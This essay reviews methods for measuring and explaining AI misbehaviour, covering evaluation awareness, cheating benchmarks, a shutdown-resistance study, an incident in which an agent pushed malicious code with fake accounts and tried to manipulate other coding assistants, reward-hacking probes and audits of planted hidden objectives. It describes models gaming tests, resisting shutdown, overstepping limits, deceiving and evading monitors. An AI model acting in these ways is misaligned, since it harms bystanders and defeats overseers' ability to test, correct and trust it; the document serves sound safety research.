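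The forecast also assumes that the model isn't choosing when to misbehave. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* raises the possibility of a model that inserts a security flaw in about one of every million pieces of code it writes. Such a model would probably pass every test before release and still do damage afterwards. Anthropic checked whether its models could misbehave this selectively if asked. It told each model how many times it would run and that 10% of the runs were tests, and asked it to output a particular word at least once outside the tests but never during them. No model succeeded in simulated deployments of more than 1,000 runs. That was reassuring in 2025, but later models may well have this ability.

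### How finely tests can rank current models

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example of cheating, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

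Each model's rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated on only one scenario would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of that scenario's runs and 4% if it cheated in all of them, so a single scenario can move a model several places in the ranking. Faisal gives a correspondingly wide confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%. The benchmark clearly shows that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash on tasks like these, but it cannot reliably rank Claude Opus 5.5 against Gemini 4 Neon. Most of the uncertainty probably comes from the choice of scenarios. If so, more runs of the same scenarios would help little, and writing new ones would help more.

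Cheating rates also depend on the test conditions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But for four models, stricter prompts sometimes led to more cheating. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all its capability evaluations. Cheating is common across these studies, but their percentages come from different tasks and instructions, so they can't be combined into one ranking.

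*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents of misbehaving agents that users described in public posts. An automated classifier rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The collection can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident over the same period or how many failures users never noticed or posted about. It is more useful as a list of failures to write tests for.

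A falling rate can be hard to interpret too. In July 2026, Forkast reported that the evaluator METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before. By November, GPT-6.2 Sol was near the top of Gray Swan's ranking. The tests differ, and OpenAI may have trained the newer model better. The newer model may also be better at noticing when a task is a test, and cheating rates alone can't rule that out.

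### When a model recognizes the test

The 3/n bound and the extreme-value forecast both assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in real use. In practice the two distributions never match exactly, and evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the mismatch worse. Even a test that closely copies a real task can mislead if the model can tell the two apart and behaves better in the test.

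The effect on the bound is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model recognizes a fraction r of the tests and behaves perfectly on those. Then only the remaining n(1 − r) tests carry any information about real use, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − r))

If the model recognizes 80% of 10,000 tests, the bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.15%, or up to 15,000 failures a day at 10 million daily uses. If it recognizes all of them, there is no bound. The developer cannot correct for this by discarding only the tests that the model says it recognizes, because r also includes those it recognizes without saying so.

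The technical blog pytholic lists scores for how well models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.834, below the human baseline of 0.921. Models have improved since. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seemed to largely distinguish evaluations from real usage. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behavior.

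A model can recognize a test and still misjudge what it measures. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deliberate underperformance, and according to Forkast, the model tried to outguess the test. In about 70% of the samples where it did so, it was completely wrong about the test's purpose and adopted strategies that didn't help it. A model that makes this mistake can make its score too high or too low.

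### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in the fall of 2025, did far better on alignment tests than earlier Claude models. But roughly 13% of its automated test transcripts included remarks that it was being tested, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions*. Apollo Research, quoted in Fortune (2025), could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness."

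Anthropic's interpretability researchers examined the model before its release, in what Anthropic believes was the first white-box audit of a leading language model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of the model and used it to compare an early stage of post-training (the training that follows pretraining) with the final model. Some of the features whose activity on the alignment tests had increased most were ones that respond to fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. Their activity on ordinary pretraining documents had hardly changed. Post-training seems to have made the model represent the artificiality of the tests more strongly.

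To find out whether this affected behavior, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness, subtracting each one at every token. Ten were features from the autoencoder. Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two short texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario."

The main test set had 100 artificial scenarios in which the model could gain something by misbehaving, for example by destroying evidence against itself. Without steering, the model's output called the scenario a test more than 80% of the time, and the model never misbehaved. Steering in any of the directions tried made it mention the test significantly less often. Some directions also led to misbehavior, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. The usually quoted figure of roughly 8% is therefore the highest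 result among the directions tried, and most of the others gave rates of 1–5% or zero.

As a control, the researchers steered along ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced talk of testing less than steering along the chosen features did, and it produced no misbehavior. Disturbing the network at that strength was therefore not enough by itself to cause misbehavior.

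The effect varied a good deal between test sets:

| Test set | Said it was a test | Misbehaved without steering | Misbehaved with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the artificial scenarios and over 40% of the research sabotage ones. The new model was clearly better on sabotage, even with steering. The difference between 8–9% and 11% on the artificial scenarios is too small to mean much with 100 prompts. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models.

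The researchers also steered the model during automated audits, in which another AI model plays the user and simulates the environment over many turns. Without steering, Claude refused to train a system on user data marked "do not use." When the researchers suppressed its "fake or suspicious content" feature, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Across these audits, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. It never scored worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

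The original score could be misleading. Under the 3/n rule, no failures in 100 independent tests would normally put the failure rate below 3%. But excluding the scenarios in which the model mentioned testing leaves fewer than 20, and the exact formula then gives an upper bound of at least 14%. The steered failure rate of 8–9% is well above the first bound but compatible with the second.

### What steering may distort

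It is tempting to read 8% as the model's true rate of misbehavior. There are several reasons not to.

The directions may represent concepts related to misbehavior as well as evaluation awareness. Anthropic considers this unlikely but can't rule it out, because the pairs of sentences don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't appear to encode ethics. The "fake or suspicious content" feature seems the most likely to have this problem. It makes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely, so a model without it might be worse at detecting wrongdoing, regardless of its evaluation awareness.

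Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one case the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, although unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios usually reason about it first. Anthropic suggests that the model may have started taking every available action, or that steering had degraded its thinking somewhat. The researchers excluded garbled responses, but subtler damage is harder to spot. They chose the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that left the model coherent. The random controls matched the features in strength but not the four sentence-pair directions, so they are a weaker check on those directions.

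The scenarios closely resembled ones that Anthropic had used in training, and the model may have behaved well on them partly for that reason. Neither the original 0% nor the steered 8% shows whether it did.

Finally, the 8% rate applies to extreme scenarios, which real users rarely create. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one use in 100,000 presents a comparable temptation. Then 10 million daily uses would include 100 such situations, and a model that misbehaves in 8% of them would misbehave about eight times a day. Nobody has a good estimate of how often these situations occur in real use, and steering can't provide one.

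The researchers also looked for the same effect without intervening. They used 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot of the model, because too few of the final version's responses left testing unmentioned. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehavior only weakly, though better than chance. This supports the idea that recognizing a test affects behavior even when the response doesn't mention it, but suggests that these features account for little of the variation between responses.

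Researchers could measure the distortion directly if they knew how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project of this kind that involves training model organisms to act differently under evaluation. Researchers can compare such a model's behavior under steering with the behavior they trained it to show outside tests. A steering method's results on Claude would be much more convincing if the method had recovered the right rate in several of these models, though a planted difference may be easier to remove than one that arises in ordinary training.

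### More realistic tests and tests from real traffic

Behavioral researchers can try to remove the cues that give a test away, and this has sometimes worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom said it was being tested during the financial crimes test, and steering didn't change its score. TheZvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that evaluation awareness can't be the main explanation for the model's better results, because it also improved in situations that could just as easily occur in real use and gave no sign of being a test. The argument is good for those situations but weaker for elaborate scenarios about blackmail or sabotage, where the suspicion of evaluation awareness arose.

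Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved more consistently than earlier models when the auditor repeated a conversation with different wording, so its behavior in tests may be a better guide to its behavior elsewhere. But Anthropic points out that consistency would also help a model subtly pursue a bad goal across many separate conversations.

Other tests have not become realistic enough to keep up with models' ability to recognize them. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its scenarios needed to be more realistic, as Futurism's *Out of Alignment* reported. It withheld the full results of the three-scenario suite for Claude Haiku 4.5, released soon afterwards, because it no longer trusted them. According to the explanation Willison quotes, its researchers expected the model to recognize the scenarios even when it didn't say so. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that the problem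 had grown by mid-2026, although its measured effect was still modest.

A more direct solution is to test models on real traffic. A developer can take a past conversation, remove the old model's last reply, have the new model write its own, and grade the result. Everything the new model reads comes from actual use, so it has no invented scenario to detect. Jones and colleagues suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or small trials for this reason, though their own experiments used generated queries. Their forecasting method should work well with such a set, because it depends on test queries being similar to deployment queries.

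Past traffic also has gaps as a test of a new model. People use a more capable model for new things, and attackers look for new weaknesses. Conversations are private, which limits who can run the tests. When the new model is an agent and takes a different action from the old one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, so someone has to simulate the rest. The simulation may contain the cues that the method was supposed to avoid.

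Tests that draw on real use can still miss a problem if they don't measure it. OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update with real users but did not measure flattery.

Jones and colleagues also propose using their forecast after release. The developer would track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk, correcting the forecast with new data as use changes. This method can't prevent the first failures, but for harms that a developer can reverse, it may give the most trustworthy estimate available.

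### What each program can settle now

Behavioral testing alone can largely show how a model will respond to everyday requests. A developer can sample real questions about chemistry or moral reasoning, measure how often the model gives excessive praise or wrong answers, and calculate reliable error bars. Knowledge of the network's internals would add little to that estimate. Behavioral tests can also separate models that cheat often from models that seldom do, and a single confirmed failure proves that a model can fail in that way, regardless of how it interpreted the situation.

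In tests of rare and tempting situations, a clean score might only mean that the model recognized the test. White-box methods now add evidence that behavioral tests lack. Steering can show that a clean score depends on the model's sense of being tested, though it can't yet supply the correct score. If misbehavior appears under steering but not under random controls, the developer has good reason to distrust the original result. If nothing changes, as with the financial crimes test, the check is inconclusive, because the result may be sound or the researchers may have steered along the wrong directions. Other white-box methods, such as natural language autoencoders, may help find cases that steering misses, where the model recognizes a test without saying so.

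The check is easy enough to run routinely. Four of the 14 directions needed only pairs of short texts, and one of those four was among the most effective in the automated audits. But the check requires access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators generally don't have for commercial models. A funded independent group can probably contribute most by writing more distinct scenarios, because having too few limits the precision of today's rankings. A researcher inside a company could do more by building tests from traffic that outsiders can't see and by using model organisms to find out how far steered results can be trusted.

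## Finding out why a model misbehaved in one case

A failure rate helps a developer decide whether to release a model, but after an incident the developer has to explain one act. For example, an agent that disables a safety check to finish its work may have misunderstood what the check was for, or it may have understood and disabled it anyway. Clearer instructions would fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

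Most explanations fall into one of four groups:

| Explanation | What it means | What should stop the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | The model has a wrong picture of its situation or instructions | Accurate facts and clear instructions |
| Over-persistence | It pursues its assigned task past limits it could recognize | A permitted route to the goal, or a limit that plainly outranks the task |
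| Reward seeking | It does whatever would score well, whether or not anyone wants it | A different way of scoring |
| Harmful aim | It has a goal of its own that the harm serves | Probably none of these |

The explanations can overlap. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks might make it persist too long, and might also make it prone to misunderstandings that let it continue.

### Reading the reasoning and changing the prompt

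In the behavioral procedure, investigators read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted and form a hypothesis about which part of the prompt caused the misbehavior. They change only that part, run the model many times with each version of the prompt, and compare how often it misbehaves. The reruns are essential because the written reasoning can omit or misstate the cause.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team followed this procedure in 2025. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of math problems. One worry was that the models valued their own survival.

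The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. On the third request, it received a message that its next request would shut it down. Only an immediate request for the next problem counted as compliance, so a model that first looked around the file system failed. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. It complied in 84% of runs when the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown if such a message appeared.

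The team then read the reasoning from the other 16%. In every case Gemini had written that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. The reasoning often raised the possibility that getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle. This suggested that the prompt hadn't made clear which of two instructions should be followed first, so the team added a sentence saying that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs, and still complied every time when the prompt added that the model would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with these prompts, in 500 runs each. In a control experiment where the shutdown order came after the models had given their answers, all three always obeyed.

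Examining activations would probably have added little to the practical conclusion. A strong survival drive should have been visible when the prompt threatened replacement, but a weak one could still exist. A model that keeps running can reach almost any goal more easily, so it might have some tendency to avoid shutdown that a clear instruction overrides. The experiment can't distinguish that model from one with no such tendency. The fix is also narrow, since it covers one conflict that somebody had already noticed. Palisade's own clarified prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it, which is a reason not to treat any particular wording as a general fix.

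### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of protected data. Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real open-source project instead. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into running harmful instructions. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

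UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going outside its limits. The prompt does not explain every case, because Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

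AISI concluded in August that Mythos 5 had acted to complete its task. AISI couldn't determine when the model understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so confusion about what was real was a serious possibility.

### What the replays changed

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that hypothesis for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Agents on long tasks run out of room for their history, so they periodically write a summary and continue from it. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model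 was on the real internet.

Mythos 5 resumed the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached a real person. In separate runs, the researchers gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone real. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16, and counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

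With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behavior did not change. With all 16, it continued attacking in all 25 runs, so the true rate of continuing is probably above 89%, by the same calculation used for a clean run of tests.

If Mythos 5 had attacked because it misunderstood the situation, correcting the misunderstanding should have reduced the attacks. But an explicit prohibition reduced them far more than facts that made it obvious the model shouldn't attack. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That fits over-persistence better than simple confusion, and a model trying to harm the maintainer would have had little reason to stop. Still, 12% is a high rate of disobedience for such a plain order. Gemini never disobeyed its clarified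 instruction, but the comparison is rough because Gemini's instruction was in the prompt and Mythos 5's was in a summary, where a model might give it less weight.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often kept attacking when, if asked, they said this would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question, since when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behavior was clear in only three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

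This mismatch has at least two possible explanations. The model may have recognized the harm while acting and gone ahead, or it may not have considered the harm until somebody asked. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so the second explanation is plausible for many of them. A developer would want to know which is right, because teaching a model to check for harm is a different task from teaching it to care about harm.

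### Convenient mistakes

Järviniemi and colleagues favor an explanation between confusion and disregard, which they call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 kept concluding that the maintainer was simulated, often from bad arguments. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. It also made the circular argument that a fair exercise must have a solution, that the attack was the only route left, and that the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise.

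The researchers listed 15 invalid arguments of this kind and found that Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model they tested. Less capable Claude models used fewer, so lack of ability doesn't explain the invalid arguments. All of the arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. As the task went on, Mythos 5 also said more often that the maintainer was simulated, without new evidence.

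The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks, because the maintainer was real and a wrong conclusion could only go in one direction. A model that suspects simulations everywhere would make the same mistakes. A better test would reverse the incentive by letting the model finish its task only if a person is real. A motivated reasoner should then make bad arguments that the person is real, while a merely suspicious model should not. The researchers describe their evidence about the cause as indirect because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

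They also checked whether the incident was a one-off by running eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for the other four. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but its reasoning for holding back was mainly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5's was mainly about scope or harm. The two models' attack rates are almost equal, but GPT-5.5 is the greater concern if the obstacles disappear.

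### What Anthropic could examine

Anthropic published its own investigation on the same day, October 23. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organizations. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). That judgment doesn't depend on whether the model knew the maintainer was real, because a fake account is meant to deceive whoever reads it.

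The two investigations had different evidence. AISI had the model's full written reasoning and its answers to questions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clear way to verify either, because both came from the model under investigation. Anthropic has the weights of Mythos 5, so its researchers can compare what the model wrote with what it computed. Lindsey lists the assessment among the projects Anthropic's interpretability team has recently invested in.

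Internal evidence would be especially useful for explaining why newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5. AISI and Anthropic still disagree about whether the cause is better training or evaluation awareness, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulated runs. The newer models did so far more often, so AISI couldn't confidently credit the improvement to training.

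The case also differs from four earlier break-ins that Anthropic examined in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in those cases the operators told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Confusion was therefore a reasonable first explanation. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found a similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning toward treating its targets as simulated.

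### Written reasoning is getting harder to rely on

The behavioral procedure works only if the model's reasoning reveals something about the decision and the model behaves in reruns as it did originally. Both conditions are becoming harder to meet with newer models.

Lindsey warns that the written reasoning of models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra may reveal less than that of their predecessors. Even a complete and readable record can mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues say Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the earlier break-ins, because Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that trusts the model's account of its situation will repeat the model's mistakes. Agents can also tamper with the record, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do with their own transcripts during the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

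A separate problem with replays is that the model may recognize them as simulations. In 89% of AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the incident because they couldn't be confident in its results. An investigator who cannot build a convincing replay has to learn as much as possible from the original run.

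That is an argument for white-box methods. A developer who has the weights and the complete text that the model read and wrote can recompute the activations from the original run, without simulating the internet or questioning the model. The text has to include the model's full reasoning, because a summary is not enough. An investigator should still read the written reasoning before trying anything else. Järviniemi and colleagues say that reading it was crucial to understanding the incident at all.

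### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 to find concepts that a model is using and could put into words, even if it does not. The readout is a small, changing set of words that are not just copied from the input or predicted to come next.

The name comes from a standard tool of calculus. Let h be the activation at some layer, and let F(h) be the list of scores that the rest of the network computes from it, one score for each word the model could produce. The Jacobian J is a table showing how much each score changes when each number in h changes slightly. For a small change δ,

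F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + Jδ

Each row of J corresponds to one word and is a direction in activation space. Moving h along the row for "France" makes the model more likely to output "France". In outline, a lens built on this idea measures how strongly an activation points along each word's direction and lists the words with the highest values. As with a sparse autoencoder, an investigator can use the lens without knowing in advance which concept mattered.

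Anthropic calls the set of these patterns the J-space. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The patterns are smaller than others in the activations, but they help produce the model's answers on tasks that need this kind of flexible thinking. When researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

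In a case like Mythos 5's, an investigator could look at the words active just before the model created a fake account. Words such as "real" or "victim" would be evidence that it recognized the harm, but they wouldn't show what it had concluded. "Real" could appear because the model had decided that the maintainer was real, was considering the question, or had just rejected the idea. Finding no such words would also be hard to interpret. The J-space plays little part in fluent speech or the recall of simple facts, so misconduct that had become a habit might leave few traces in it.

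### Probes for reward hacking

A probe is simpler when investigators already know what they are looking for. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, began by computing a direction from simple artificial examples of code, using the method Vennemeyer and colleagues used for flattery.

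A direction found this way might reflect an accident of the examples, such as their length. To check, the researchers searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in actual use. Another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to represent something like gaming a measure.

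Goodfire's researchers then built probes to detect the signal while agents worked. They report that the probes caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning had missed, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data. Running a probe also takes much less compute than having a second language model read every transcript. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three common agent benchmarks. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, so the figure covers more than outright sabotage.

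How far an investigator can trust an alarm depends on how common the behavior is. Let t be the share of runs with reward hacking, c the share of those that the probe catches, and f the share of honest runs that set it off by mistake. Then

share of alarms that are correct = ct / (ct + f(1 − t))

Suppose a hypothetical probe flags 90% of runs that involve reward hacking and 1% of runs that don't. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, about 99% of the probe's alarms are correct. If only one run in a thousand involves it, about 8% of the alarms are correct, and an investigator who acted on a single alarm would usually be wrong. A probe that works well on today's open models could therefore be a poor basis for accusing a model that rarely cheats.

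The internet passages also point to a likely source of false alarms, since a model can read about cheating without cheating. An agent that notices a shortcut and decides against it might activate the same direction as one that takes it. Goodfire's title claims more than this evidence supports. The direction shows that the model represents the idea of gaming a test, which is only part of knowing that it is gaming one.

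### When a readout counts as a cause

An internal readout is best treated as a source of hypotheses. It is a better source than the model's written output because it may reveal a concept the model never wrote down. But a concept can be active without affecting what the model does, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sought independent confirmation of their readouts.

An investigator can check an explanation of an incident with replays like AISI's. Suppose the lens shows "simulation" shortly before each attack. The investigator first compares those runs with ones in which the model did not attack, since a word that appears equally often in both cannot explain the attacks. The investigator then weakens the pattern in the activations, resumes the task 25 times and counts the attacks. As a control, the investigator weakens random patterns by the same amount, as in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.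 If the model still attacks every time, the belief that it was in a simulation was probably an excuse or a by-product. If it stops, the belief helped cause the attacks, and editing the prompt to remove that belief should also reduce them.

Even a successful check explains why a model tends to misbehave rather than why it did so in a particular run. Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in nine runs and stayed within them in 34, and some of the difference may be due to chance. This hardly matters for fixing the model, because a developer can only change the tendency.

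Without access to the model's activations, outside investigators can do only the behavioral part of this work. AISI could replay the incident and question the model. It is also sharing its transcripts with METR for independent review.

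## Finding an objective that a model hides

After an incident, investigators know what the model did and have to work out why. A model with a hidden objective may leave no incident to investigate, because it behaves well whenever misbehaving would expose it. If an audit finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the model is harmless or the audit was too weak. Researchers therefore test their audits on models whose objectives they already know.

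### Planting an objective

An auditing game is a fair way to compare the two research programs because everyone investigates the same model organism, and the people who planted its flaw can check every answer. With an ordinary model, a persuasive explanation based on activations might be wrong without anyone finding out.

Later studies use the model organism that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Its objective is to exploit the mistakes of reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the makers planted this objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first added invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford study to its training text. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were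 harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

To win, investigators have to identify the motive behind all the habits, not just notice one of them, such as the chocolate. The model's makers can check that the motive exists by testing whether the model also acts on the five preferences left out of the later training. If it does, it has probably learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

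### Games with human investigators

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in this first large game found the objective. That is encouraging, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with any true success rate from about 19% to 99%. Games with people are also hard to repeat, because people remember the answer when they investigate the same model again. In another game from 2025, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

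*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor studied the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours, whereas tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32.

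The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always noted the sabotage when it reviewed individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of them into averages and a summary. Even the two innocent models behaved worse than released Claude models, so a few clear cases of sabotage did not stand out. The human auditor found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. In one, a user asked a saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, and the model's supposed fix emptied the lists of patterns that the monitor looked for.

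None of the saboteurs had been trained to avoid detection, and one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". Anthropic's audit can therefore catch a model that makes little effort to hide, provided a person reads the transcripts, but this is much weaker evidence that it can catch one that hides well.

### AuditBench

Researchers can repeat a game hundreds of times if AI agents replace the human investigators. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced several such agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One, which held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

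AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 flaws in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in four ways, producing 56 models. The flaws include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half the models learned their flaw from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it.

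Sheshadri and colleagues report that, when asked, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the others on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained all of them not to confess. Some learned only from examples of evasive answers, while others were also penalized for confessing, which brought their confession rates down to 1–2%.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most experiments it had one extra tool. After using a limited amount of text, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. This scoring is generous, because a real auditor would not know which guess was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool, so each rate for a single tool in this table comes from 896 runs.

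| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are black-box methods that take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In the second method, it writes the next message as if it were the user. In prefilling, it continues a reply whose first words the investigator has chosen. A second language model, the helper, writes up to 100 varied prompts at once, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, these tools did not improve on ordinary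 chat.

The researchers tried five white-box tools: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which reads off the words a middle layer would predict if it were the last) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the matching demonstration-trained models. On models with the stronger training against confession, agents with white-box tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than agents without them.

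Much of the apparent advantage of black-box methods depends on how the researchers planted the flaws. Text completion found the flaw in about 85% of runs on document-trained models, but its overall rate of 58% implies a rate of only about 31% on the other half. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw tends to write similar documents when asked to continue a text. A model with a real flaw is unlikely to have been trained on 40,000 documents describing it.

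The models that were hardest to audit had learned from demonstrations and been penalized for confessing. Tools averaged a 22.2% success rate on these models, and none beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Some of these successes probably came from finding flaws like flattery, which appear in ordinary replies and are hardly hidden.

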